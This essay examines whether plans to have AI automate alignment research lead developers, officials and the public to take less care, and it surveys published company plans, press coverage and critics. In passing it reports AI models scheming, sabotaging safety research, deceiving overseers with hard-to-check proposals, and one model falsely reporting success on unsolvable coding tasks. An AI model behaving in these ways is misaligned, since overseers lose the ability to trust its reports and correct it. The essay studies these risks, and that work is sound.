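# Moral hazard and false reassurance from promises that AI will solve alignment

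## Automated alignment, moral hazard and false reassurance defined

In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the research on making AI safe, while people direct or check their work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, expect to depend on it. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), they have effectively admitted that once AI systems start improving themselves, AI will also have to take over the work of keeping them safe.

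That expectation can change what people do now. A company that counts on better tools next year may put less into safety this year, and a legislator who has heard that a solution is coming may see less need for a law. Some of these responses may be sensible, but others may be what economists call moral hazard, which is taking less care when other people would bear the harm. However, people use the term "moral hazard" for several different things, and each needs different evidence.

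### The plan to have AI align AI

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. The term refers to the system's motives, so an aligned system can still be too weak to do what its user asks. Transformer points out that a system running a huge phishing campaign for a scammer is also aligned, with the scammer.

Most current alignment methods depend on human judgement. People grade a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they approved of. This fails when the graders can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. OpenAI's researchers gave this problem as their reason when they announced in 2023 that they would build an automated alignment researcher. They said people would not be able to reliably supervise a superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best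 humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Alignment research is unusually hard to grade. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper implies, where they may not. Researchers can run a benchmark to check whether training made a model more capable, but they can't test whether it is trustworthy by giving it the means to do serious harm and waiting to see what happens. Instead they test stand-ins, such as a model's honesty under questioning or the behaviour of weaker, safer models, and then have to judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.

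Time is another reason to automate alignment research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that human researchers are too slow and too few to keep up if AI begins to speed up AI development. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human input. Anthropic, an AI developer, makes the same argument in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which says automation should let safety research keep pace.

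In outline, the plan goes like this:

1. People build an AI system that can do useful alignment research, and satisfy themselves that it is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. They run many copies of it. Together with human researchers, the copies work out how to align the next, more capable system and assemble the evidence that it is safe.
3. If the evidence is good enough, the developer deploys the new system, which joins the workforce studying the one after it. With each round people do less of the research and more of the reviewing.

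Bowkis and colleagues describe this as a chain from Agent N to Agent N+1, where each link produces an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The estimate might rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hope is that small steps in capability will keep the research needed to align Agent N+1 within Agent N's abilities. The chain requires a trustworthy first agent, but the alignment researchers who spoke to Transformer knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research on its own.

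Researchers disagree about how much people would still be doing by the end. Carlsmith aims for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, and he stresses that people could keep evaluating its work. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that this evaluation would mean much. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule an opaque program that has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and he expects people to find it even harder to challenge a superhuman system's approval of a still more capable one. If people stop contributing altogether, building the automated researcher will have been their last alignment work. Conitzer thinks automated alignment would be better than nothing in that situation, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

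Parts of the plan already work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a method and trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip to try to raise its safety scores. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours. But the team chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, so that they could judge fixes by their scores instead of relying on fallible human judgment. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, while the title of Anthropic's announcement drops that qualifier and adds "reliably".

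The limit matters because alignment involves several kinds of work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, making particular systems more aligned, and the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Chen and colleagues' result applies to work that can be scored, and is weak evidence about the conceptual work, which includes deciding how to score the rest.

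Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways automated alignment research could fail. A scheming agent may sabotage the research. The researchers may find no solution and know that they haven't. Or the evidence may be convincing but wrong, so that the developer deploys a misaligned system believing it is safe. They expect undetected errors to be a bigger problem in automated research than in human research. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss, and agents built from the same model are likely to share blind spots. As an early example, they note that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples on coding tasks with no solution.

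### Moral hazard

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The phrase comes from nineteenth-century insurance, where it could refer to arson, carelessness or bad character. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) quotes a writer who complained in 1885 that the phrase involved "rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception".

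Economists made the idea of moral hazard more precise. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), Kenneth Arrow observed that insurance ideally covers events outside the insured person's control, but that this condition never fully holds in real life. A fire may be largely bad luck, but carelessness makes it more likely. For example, a warehouse owner with full fire cover might decide against an expensive sprinkler system. He doesn't want the warehouse to burn down, but he would have to pay for the sprinklers, and most of the money they saved would be the insurer's.

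In his 1968 reply to Arrow on moral hazard, Mark Pauly argued that insured patients seek more care as a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", as quoted in *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from the health-economics institute Penn LDI. Everyone who buys the insurance shares the cost of one patient's extra visits, so no single patient has a reason to hold back. Pauly concluded that full insurance may not be the best arrangement even for people who dislike risk, and Arrow agreed in print.

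Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, modeled the mechanism in general terms. The problem arises when people share a risk and one of them changes the odds through actions the others cannot observe. In his example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would pay a flat wage and require one unit of effort. When the owner sees only how long the machine ran, the best contract must tie pay to running time. This exposes the repairman to bad luck, and his effort still falls to half a unit. Holmstrom also showed that any extra information about the hidden action, however imperfect, can leave both sides better off.

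An AI developer fits this description fairly well. It decides how much care to take, outsiders see only part of what it does, and if a powerful system escaped control, most of the harm would fall on people with no stake in the company. Those people carry the risk as an insurer would, but they did not agree to it and are not paid for it.

The term "moral hazard" fits poorly in one respect, because an insurer pays after a fire, whereas a promised technology that never arrives gives no protection. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* discusses a similar worry, that talk of artificially cooling the planet weakens efforts to cut emissions. The essay calls "moral hazard" a misnomer for this and instead describes it as one measure crowding out another, an effect it treats as real whatever the name.

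### Cases that resemble moral hazard

Risk compensation means taking less care because one feels better protected, regardless of who bears the loss. An example is a cyclist who rides faster after putting on a helmet. He risks injury to himself, he already has the helmet, and he is right that it offers some protection. The warehouse owner is different because he doesn't think his building is any safer than before.

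The idea owes much to the economist Sam Peltzman. According to the review *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, he proposed that each person has a target level of risk, so drivers of safer cars will drive more aggressively. How often people behave this way is contested. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, describes Peltzman's 1975 results on car safety standards as since proven wrong. Where the effect does appear, it may not involve any calculation. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) attached an eye tracker to either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in a laboratory task, although a helmet could not make the task any safer.

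Mitigation deterrence, a term from climate policy, occurs when people reduce or delay present measures because they expect a later technology to do the same job. Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020) describes how authorities for years approved new coal power stations on the condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready", so that operators could add the equipment later. This was not risk compensation, because no protection was yet in place. Nor was it moral hazard, which would require officials to relax because someone else would bear the damage. Many other people would bear it, but the approvals were based on the future equipment. Officials also did not need to misjudge the odds of capture being added, since one who judged them correctly might still have preferred a power station now and capture later.

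False reassurance is more confidence that someone has a risk under control than the evidence warrants. The systematic review *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* found that an all-clear after a cancer scare can make patients slower to seek help for new symptoms. A benign breast diagnosis gave some women a sense of security that lasted many years, even though women with a benign biopsy can have two to three times the usual risk of a later cancer. These patients are overconfident even though they bear the loss themselves, the test does not protect them from it, and they are not waiting for a new technology. The review also found that some patients delayed because they had felt poorly supported the first time and did not want to go back.

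### What a charge of moral hazard has to show

Precaution, in the broad sense, is any present cost that people accept to reduce a future harm, such as safety research, slower development or regulation. A critic who accuses someone of moral hazard over automated alignment has to show four things:

1. The person or organisation expects AI to solve alignment, or most of it.
2. They take less precaution because of that expectation.
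3. The drop is larger than the odds of success, weighed against everything at stake, would justify.
4. Other people bear the cost if the expectation proves wrong.

The weaker charges need less.

| Charge | Holds the expectation | Takes less care because of it | Drop exceeds what the odds justify | Others bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Mitigation deterrence | Needed, about a later technology | Needed | Only to call it harmful | Not needed |
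| Risk compensation | Needed, as a feeling of protection | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| False reassurance | Needed, and stronger than the evidence warrants | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The word "because" is the hardest part to prove. A company may cut safety spending because money is short or a rival is ahead, and would have done so even if it had not expected an automated researcher. The same behaviour can have quite different causes, as with the cancer patients who stayed away because they had felt unsupported.

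A drop in care is also not a fault in itself. Reynolds, in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern*, applies the economics of substitutes, in which doing somewhat less of one thing to reduce a harm can leave everyone better off when a second way of reducing it becomes available. In the case of AI alignment, this is called rational reliance, which means doing less now because better tools will probably come, but only as much less as the odds and the full social stakes justify. Rational reliance meets the first two conditions but not the third.

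Who bears the loss also affects which remedies might work. A developer that would bear the whole loss itself would normally cut care too far only if it misjudged the odds, and better evidence might correct that. When most of the loss falls on others, a developer can judge the odds perfectly and still take too little care, much as Pauly's patients made extra visits because others paid for them. Better evidence would then change little. Liability or outside inspection might help more, since liability changes what the developer stands to lose and inspection changes what others can see.

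Jebari and colleagues object to framing the problem as moral hazard, at least in climate policy. An insurer can do little except set the terms and price of a policy, so it has to ask whether cover is still worth selling once customers grow careless. A government can back the new technology and require the old precautions at the same time, and Jebari and colleagues worry that constant talk of moral hazard encourages people to think they must choose between the two. This is a fair objection to treating moral hazard as a sufficient reason to reject automated alignment, but it leaves open whether people are taking less care.

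### Whose care might drop

Developers have the most precautions to give up. They could move staff and computing power away from methods that protect today's models, or release the next model sooner with a weaker safety case. They could also resist pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI is developed so that safety measures can keep up. Outsiders would bear most of the harm, so all four conditions can apply.

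A developer might also cite the plan without believing in it. Carlsmith calls this worry "cover" and lists it separately from "complacency", where people lose sight of how much work remains for humans. Cover falls outside the test because nobody holds the expectation, but it could do just as much damage. Carlsmith accepts that both could happen. He responds to cover by judging the idea on its merits and looking for other ways to limit its misuse, and to complacency by demanding a detailed account of how responsibility would pass to AI.

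For safety researchers, a drop in effort would mean leaving the hard conceptual problems to future models, or checking an AI's results less closely than a colleague's. Some postponement is sensible, since there is little point in spending a year on something a tool will soon do in a week. Outsiders would struggle to see the drop, because it would consist mainly of projects that researchers never started.

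Officials could delay a bill, weaken its requirements or accept a company's assurances when they would otherwise have sent an inspector. Because they decide on behalf of others, their decisions easily meet the condition that someone else bears the consequences. It is harder to show that promises of automated alignment caused those decisions, since governments have many other reasons to leave an industry alone.

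Among the public, a drop would look like less worry about AI or less support for regulation. Most people would themselves be harmed in any disaster, so moral hazard in the strict sense hardly applies to them, except perhaps where the harm would fall on people not yet born. Mitigation deterrence and false reassurance fit better and are easier to test, since a researcher can tell one group about the promised fix, tell another nothing, and compare their answers.

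## What AI developers have said about using AI to solve alignment

Anyone alleging moral hazard must first show that somebody expects AI to solve alignment, or most of it. The best evidence of what developers expect is their published statements, which include research goals, forecasts, commitments and justifications. A research goal is something a company is trying to do, and a company can pursue a goal it will probably miss. A forecast comes closest to showing an expectation, because it states what the company thinks will happen. In a commitment, the company binds itself to do something, such as spend money or report a failure. In a justification, the company gives automated alignment as a reason for doing something else, usually building more capable AI.

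OpenAI has published the most detailed plans for using AI to solve alignment. Much of what developers have said on the subject comes from one researcher, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and now leads a team at Anthropic.

### OpenAI's 2022 plan

Leike set out the idea in a March 2022 post, which *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes. He argued that people might be unable to solve alignment completely, but could instead aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable ones. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more ideas, and people would only need to recognise the good ones. Leike also pointed out the serious drawback that a system built for alignment research might speed up ordinary AI research even more, because the two involve much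 of the same daily work.

In *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), OpenAI set out a plan to train AI systems on human feedback, then to help people judge work that is hard to judge unaided, and finally to do alignment research. It wanted to have AI do almost all of the intellectual labour, while its own researchers moved from producing research to reviewing it. It set no date and said it didn't know when its models would be capable enough to contribute much. It promised to share its alignment research when this was safe, and to give outside alignment researchers access to a useful model once it had one.

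In its list of limitations, OpenAI conceded that the least capable model that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned. If so, OpenAI wrote, "we won't get much help from our own systems". It also acknowledged that AI assistants might amplify small biases in the evaluation of other models, and that it was underinvesting in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

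Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about alignment, disagreed with the plan but strongly welcomed its publication. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, their colleague Rob explained that a written plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot inconsistencies. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had one.

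*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* lists six assumptions that must hold for the plan to work. One is that OpenAI would use its models mainly for alignment research and slow its capabilities work when necessary. OpenAI had not explained how it would do either.

### The four-year goal

In July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and running it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem.

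Leike and Sutskever admitted that nobody at OpenAI knew how to steer or control a superintelligent AI or stop it from going rogue. They were optimistic but said they were "not guaranteed to succeed". In a footnote, they said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that they had solved it, which is a demanding test because OpenAI can't declare success on its own.

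Leike gave more detail three weeks later in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He said the deadline was mid-2027. After two years the team should have a good idea of how to align the automated researcher, and after three it should have nearly finished building one. If the models were capable enough by the deadline but the alignment methods weren't ready, Leike said, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". If the models were too weak, the project could run late, which he thought acceptable because the danger would also be less urgent.

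He called the plan "somewhat crazy" because it relied on AI to solve a problem that people were creating by building AI, but he thought it was likely to succeed. He said independent auditors should check OpenAI's results, because companies find it easy to convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe.

The compute pledge looks precise but is hard to check. Leike explained that it covered the compute OpenAI already had or had ordered, so the pledged amount would become a smaller share of the company's compute as OpenAI grew. If total compute rose fivefold, a fifth of the old total would be only 4% of the new one. OpenAI published neither the total nor a schedule for spending the team's share, so outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping the pledge. The team has since collapsed, as Transformer notes, although its deadline has not yet passed.

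### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic had described its strategy in *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023. It argued that people would be unable to provide enough good feedback to train advanced models, and that AI systems would have to "partially supervise themselves" or help people supervise them. It also expected better alignment methods to make models more useful for alignment research. But it did not make an automated alignment researcher its goal, and it gave no dates. AI-assisted supervision was one of six research directions, and Anthropic said it was ready to change its plans as it learned more.

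Anthropic's main caveat was that nobody knew whether alignment would be easy, achievable with a great deal of work, or practically impossible. If it proved impossible, Anthropic wrote, developers must not build very advanced AI, and the company's role would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough to call for a halt, and it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. OpenAI's Superalignment announcement said only that if the team lacked confidence in its solutions, its findings would hopefully help people plan.

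Individual Anthropic staff have gone further than the company did in 2023. In *The Checklist*, one of its safety researchers expects that if adequate safeguards exist by the time models are broadly superhuman, it will probably be because AI has greatly accelerated safety research.

Google DeepMind gave automation a smaller role. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) agreed that developers should automate alignment research when feasible, but they saw this as a way to speed the research up "rather than as the primary aim to which we should aspire", and contrasted their view with OpenAI's. In the near term, they wanted AI to help with supervision, for example by having two copies of a model show a human judge flaws in each other's answers. They also thought AI might have to take on more safety work if AI development began to accelerate itself.

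Shah and colleagues focused on methods that developers could quickly add to current systems, and called the result "a roadmap rather than a solution". They left the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. They therefore made no promise about the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had set out to solve.

Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, do not appear to have published comparable plans, though they may still intend to automate alignment research. Transformer writes that AI companies have effectively admitted they will hand safety work to AI. The published plans support this best for OpenAI, and much less for the industry as a whole.

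### New dates for a different goal

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These dates were for automating AI research in general, whereas the deadline it set in 2023 was for aligning superintelligence. Automating AI research could help with alignment, but it could also make models more capable.

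OpenAI warned in the livestream that it might be "completely wrong" about these dates, according to the partial transcript *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*. It also acknowledged that value alignment, meaning what an AI system fundamentally cares about, was "definitely not solved yet". In an earlier statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it believed that greater intelligence could help align superintelligence, "but it's not yet proven".

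By June 2026, OpenAI was describing its 2028 goal in softer terms. In *Built for broad benefit*, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 the company "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its staff. That is less ambitious than a true automated researcher, although they still listed building one among the company's three main goals.

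They also justified that goal by writing that OpenAI would need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment. A company could believe that alignment depends on automation and still think automation was unlikely to succeed.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It used "intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its figures fit that limited description. In August, its research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

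OpenAI set this goal, defined the term and took the measurements, so outsiders can't confirm that it succeeded. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported in 2025 that Altman had said, as part of the original goal, that the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of chips. The 2026 announcement gives no chip count.

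In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems, and that it could not assume safety work would keep pace. It hoped automated research would help solve alignment, but said this did not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement. It promised to slow or stop development if the risk became unacceptable, and said it had already paused some training after a security incident.

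### Leike's 2026 assessment

Leike had become more optimistic by January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that it increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence came from automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models had improved considerably over six months of 2025. One kind of misbehaviour, models working against the people they served as agents, had fallen to "essentially 0" after fairly simple changes to training. Leike called the measure very imperfect, but the best available.

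He wrote that the problem OpenAI had set itself in 2023, aligning systems whose work people can't understand, was still unsolved. Researchers can still read and understand what today's models produce, and many current methods depend on that. Anthropic had also spent much of 2025 trying to supervise models on hard, fuzzy tasks without making much progress, and alignment research is such a task.

Leike was optimistic anyway because his target was nearer. In 2023 the team was supposed to build an automated researcher and then use it to align superintelligence. In 2026 he argued that people only had to build a model that was as good as they were at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. The model could then work on aligning superintelligence. He thought this researcher was "in sight", since Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, alignment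 managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This is good evidence that the tools help, but not that a model could do the research alone.

Leike suggested ways around the fuzzy tasks, such as having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. Repeating an experiment can catch a fluke, though it won't help if the experiment measured the wrong thing. He ended by cautioning that even if a problem is solvable, people still have to do the work of solving it.

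### What outsiders could check

Only one of these statements sets a date for solving alignment. OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher without having solved alignment.

| Statement | Kind | Main audience | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022: hand almost all alignment research to AI | Research goal | Researchers and possible recruits | Nothing with a date |
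| OpenAI, 2022: give outside alignment researchers access to a useful model | Commitment | Researchers | Whether access followed, but with no deadline |
| Anthropic, 2023: AI will have to help supervise AI | Forecast | Companies, officials and civil society | Nothing with a date |
| OpenAI, 2023: solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Research goal | Researchers and possible recruits | Whether the field agrees by mid-2027 |
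| OpenAI, 2023: devote 20% of compute secured to date | Commitment | Researchers and possible recruits | Very little without the total |
| Leike, in Filan, 2023: tell the public if the team misses its goal | Commitment | Safety researchers | Whether OpenAI reports back in 2027 |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025: automate alignment research when feasible | Research goal | Researchers | Nothing with a date |
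| OpenAI's livestream, 2025: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Research goal | General public | The date, though OpenAI defines success |
| Leike, in *Alignment is not solved*, 2026: an automated alignment researcher is in sight | Forecast | Researchers | Nothing with a date |
| Altman and Pachocki, 2026: progress on alignment needs AI researchers | Justification | General public | Nothing with a date |
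| OpenAI, 2026: slow or stop if the risk is unacceptable | Commitment | General public | Whether it pauses, though OpenAI judges the risk |

Leike is the clearest example of someone who expects automated alignment to work, as he has said so repeatedly. The companies are more careful in their official documents, where they describe it as something to attempt or something they will need, and seldom predict that it will work.

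### How the press retold the plans

Many people probably learned of these plans through news reports. Reporters generally kept the main point but sometimes left out its conditions or presented a goal as a prediction. Under the 2022 plan, human researchers would review AI's work, but The Decoder, a technology news site, described that part of the plan under the heading "AI aligns itself".

Coverage of OpenAI's Superalignment announcement dropped or changed some of its qualifications. A Reuters story, which ran in the South China Morning Post as *ChatGPT maker's mission to prevent AI from 'going rogue'*, reported OpenAI's admission that it had no solution. It also quoted a critic, Connor Leahy, who feared that the first human-level system could run amok before anyone got it to work on safety. But the story left out the warning that success wasn't guaranteed, and its headline said the project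 would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute, without the qualifier "to date". *AISN 14*, a newsletter for readers interested in AI safety, also omitted the qualifier. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* reported the compute pledge correctly but wrote that the team "expects" to solve the core problems in four years, whereas OpenAI had called this a goal.

AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) made a different mistake by reporting that the new team would concentrate on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. OpenAI had said that other teams were already doing that work, and that the new team would study systems that did not exist yet. Someone who read only AIwire's article could have mistaken uncertain research on future systems for an improvement in the safety of current ones.

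Some news reports also made the October 2025 dates sound firmer than OpenAI had. Bellan (2025)'s headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, presented an internal goal as a plain prediction, although her opening paragraph said only that OpenAI was "tracking toward" it. The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction", and The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* called them an official timeline. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, by contrast, quoted Altman's warning that "we may totally fail at this goal".

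Reports on the intern milestone in September 2026 were more careful. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". Engadget's headline, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, attributed the claim to the company, and the article noted that Altman had originally called the goal only "plausible".

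## The case that the promise lowers caution

Some critics think plans like OpenAI's do harm before anyone has carried them out. If company leaders, officials and the public believe that later AI will do the hard part of alignment, they have less reason to pay for safety today, or to insist on it. The critics include researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and several independent writers on AI safety. Their argument is scattered across many essays, but it comes down to four premises:

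1. The people who make decisions about AI expect later AI systems to do the hard part of alignment.
2. They therefore spend less on safety now, or demand less of it.
3. The solution may fail, come too late or only seem to work.
4. If that happens, people who never agreed to the risk bear most of the loss.

### What decision-makers expect

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Anthropic seems to treat having AI solve the problem as a central part of its strategy. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* describes such plans as an admission of defeat. It argues that the companies find alignment too hard to solve themselves, so they intend to give it to AI systems that don't exist yet, using a method nobody has tried. The essay compares them to a space agency that has only wooden rockets,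 has no idea what material could withstand burning fuel, and takes comfort in having switched from maple to oak.

But a company can adopt a plan without expecting much from it. Its leaders may think the plan will probably fail, but that a rival would otherwise build superintelligence with even less care. The essay calls this reasoning wrong but understandable, and complains that nobody seems to have given it openly while working directly on superintelligence. It argues that every such plan should begin with a warning that the plan is frighteningly risky and that the company would prefer a coordinated slowdown.

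OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its plan to use AI to solve alignment was not guaranteed to succeed, so it is hard to say that the company as a whole expects the plan to work, though Leike clearly does. The critics offer no evidence about what legislators or the public expect.

### Whether they do less as a result

Simon Lermen, in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, suspects that the plan's main effect may be to give people who are advancing AI "a story to tell to worried people". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) similarly describes the industry's work on aligning superintelligence as minimal, and says this work often seems to serve as "a fig leaf to ward off regulation". Both accusations are versions of what Carlsmith calls cover, where the promise only has to satisfy an employee or legislator who would otherwise have objected.

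*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* describes how a loss of caution could reinforce itself. When developers conceal how hard alignment is, the rest of the world takes the risk less seriously, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Without an agreement, cautious developers feel they have no choice but to follow the risky plan of having AI solve alignment.

People could also relax without anyone misleading them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody will ever solve alignment once and for all, because human values keep changing and no procedure can guarantee a complex system's behaviour in every situation. Anyone who postpones other protections until alignment is solved may therefore postpone them forever. Besides automated alignment, he criticises MIRI, which wants to stop AI development until someone solves the problem,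 for assuming that it can be solved permanently.

*The Problem* cites the fate of OpenAI's Superalignment team as evidence of neglect. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it, amid resignations, and Leike said the company had severely under-resourced it. This is good evidence that OpenAI put less into safety than its announcement suggested, but it does little to show that the promise was the reason, because a company counting on automated alignment would have wanted to keep the team building it.

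Low caution might also have come before the promise. A commenter on *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* suggested, without fully believing it, that most people at OpenAI were never very concerned about alignment and that the alignment team had little say over how fast the company moved. On this pessimistic interpretation, the team could at least develop tools for doing a lot of alignment research quickly, in case a frightening incident changed minds at the company. If that interpretation is right, abandoning the plan would not have made OpenAI more careful.

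The critics could reply that a plan that began as a response to low caution can still help keep caution low, by giving worried people a reason to stop pressing for more. To show this, they would need to know what those people would have demanded if nobody had mentioned automated alignment, and they have no such comparison. Some supporters of the plan also want more caution. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* defends automated alignment as a response to the danger that AI will speed up its own development. It also says that pausing at roughly human-level AI for even a few years would massively improve the situation, though it calls a pause unlikely.

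### How the solution could fall short

Lermen's essay replies to the philosopher William MacAskill, who expects AI to advance slowly enough that people can use it to align its successors. Lermen thinks this help will probably come too late. Capabilities research is easier to check than alignment research, so he expects AI to become good at it first. He also doubts that more labour is what alignment needs. He compares the problem to an excavation. Enough workers with shovels will eventually clear a site that is all sand, but they will get stuck if there is bedrock underneath.

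One reader objected that Lermen should have judged the plan as if a company were really trying to make it work and had some lead over its rivals. Lermen replied that he was addressing what is realistically happening. That is the right standard for a charge of moral hazard, because anyone who relaxes now is depending on what companies will actually do.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the plan to fail even if there is time. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would also be smart enough to deceive people, who could not tell its correct proposals from its mistakes or traps. Developers might keep rejecting proposals until the AI produced one too complicated for them to find fault with. This would remove only the flaws they could see. A 2023 critique, *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, adds that using each AI to align the next is "at best a large game of telephone", in which errors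 carry over from one system to the next.

Other researchers are much more hopeful. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that today's ordinary training methods could plausibly produce systems that keep following instructions even when they gain far more power to act than they had in training. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Some of the new optimism comes from models having improved in small steps, which lets developers correct mistakes as they go. Leike made this argument, but warned in the same article that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

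The premise is only that the solution may fall short, so it holds even at Dalrymple's lower estimate. The odds matter more when judging whether a particular drop in care is excessive. Someone who relaxes somewhat after concluding that the risk has fallen from 45% to 6% may be behaving sensibly. MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause extinction, so in its view almost any relaxation is too much.

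### Who would bear the loss

Leike points out that everyone developing advanced AI has an incentive to align it with themselves. A catastrophe that killed everyone else would kill the developers too, so they can't pass the loss on to an insurer as a warehouse owner can.

*My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan* replies that this incentive has to compete with others. Developers also want to make money, keep investors happy, avoid looking foolish to their peers and use AI to cure diseases. They will have to decide without knowing for certain whether a system is safe. Some experts will call a training run dangerous while others call it fine, and a company that badly wants to go ahead can side with the optimists.

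The head of an AI company could die along with billions of other people, but he stands to receive far more than an equal share of the profits. He might therefore accept a risk that most of those people would refuse. A developer's wish to align AI with himself does not protect everyone else either, since a system that does what its owner wants can still harm other people. This premise is the hardest of the four to dispute.

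### False reassurance without deception

Developers don't have to be reckless or dishonest for things to go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues describe how conscientious researchers could reach a dangerously wrong conclusion with the help of AI agents that aren't scheming.

Such researchers have to rely on stand-ins for alignment. Besides honesty tests, these might include warning signs in the agent's internal activity, or experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The researchers then have to decide how much they can infer from the results about an agent with real power.

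That decision has no answer key. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define exactly what a bus is. Research is harder to judge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

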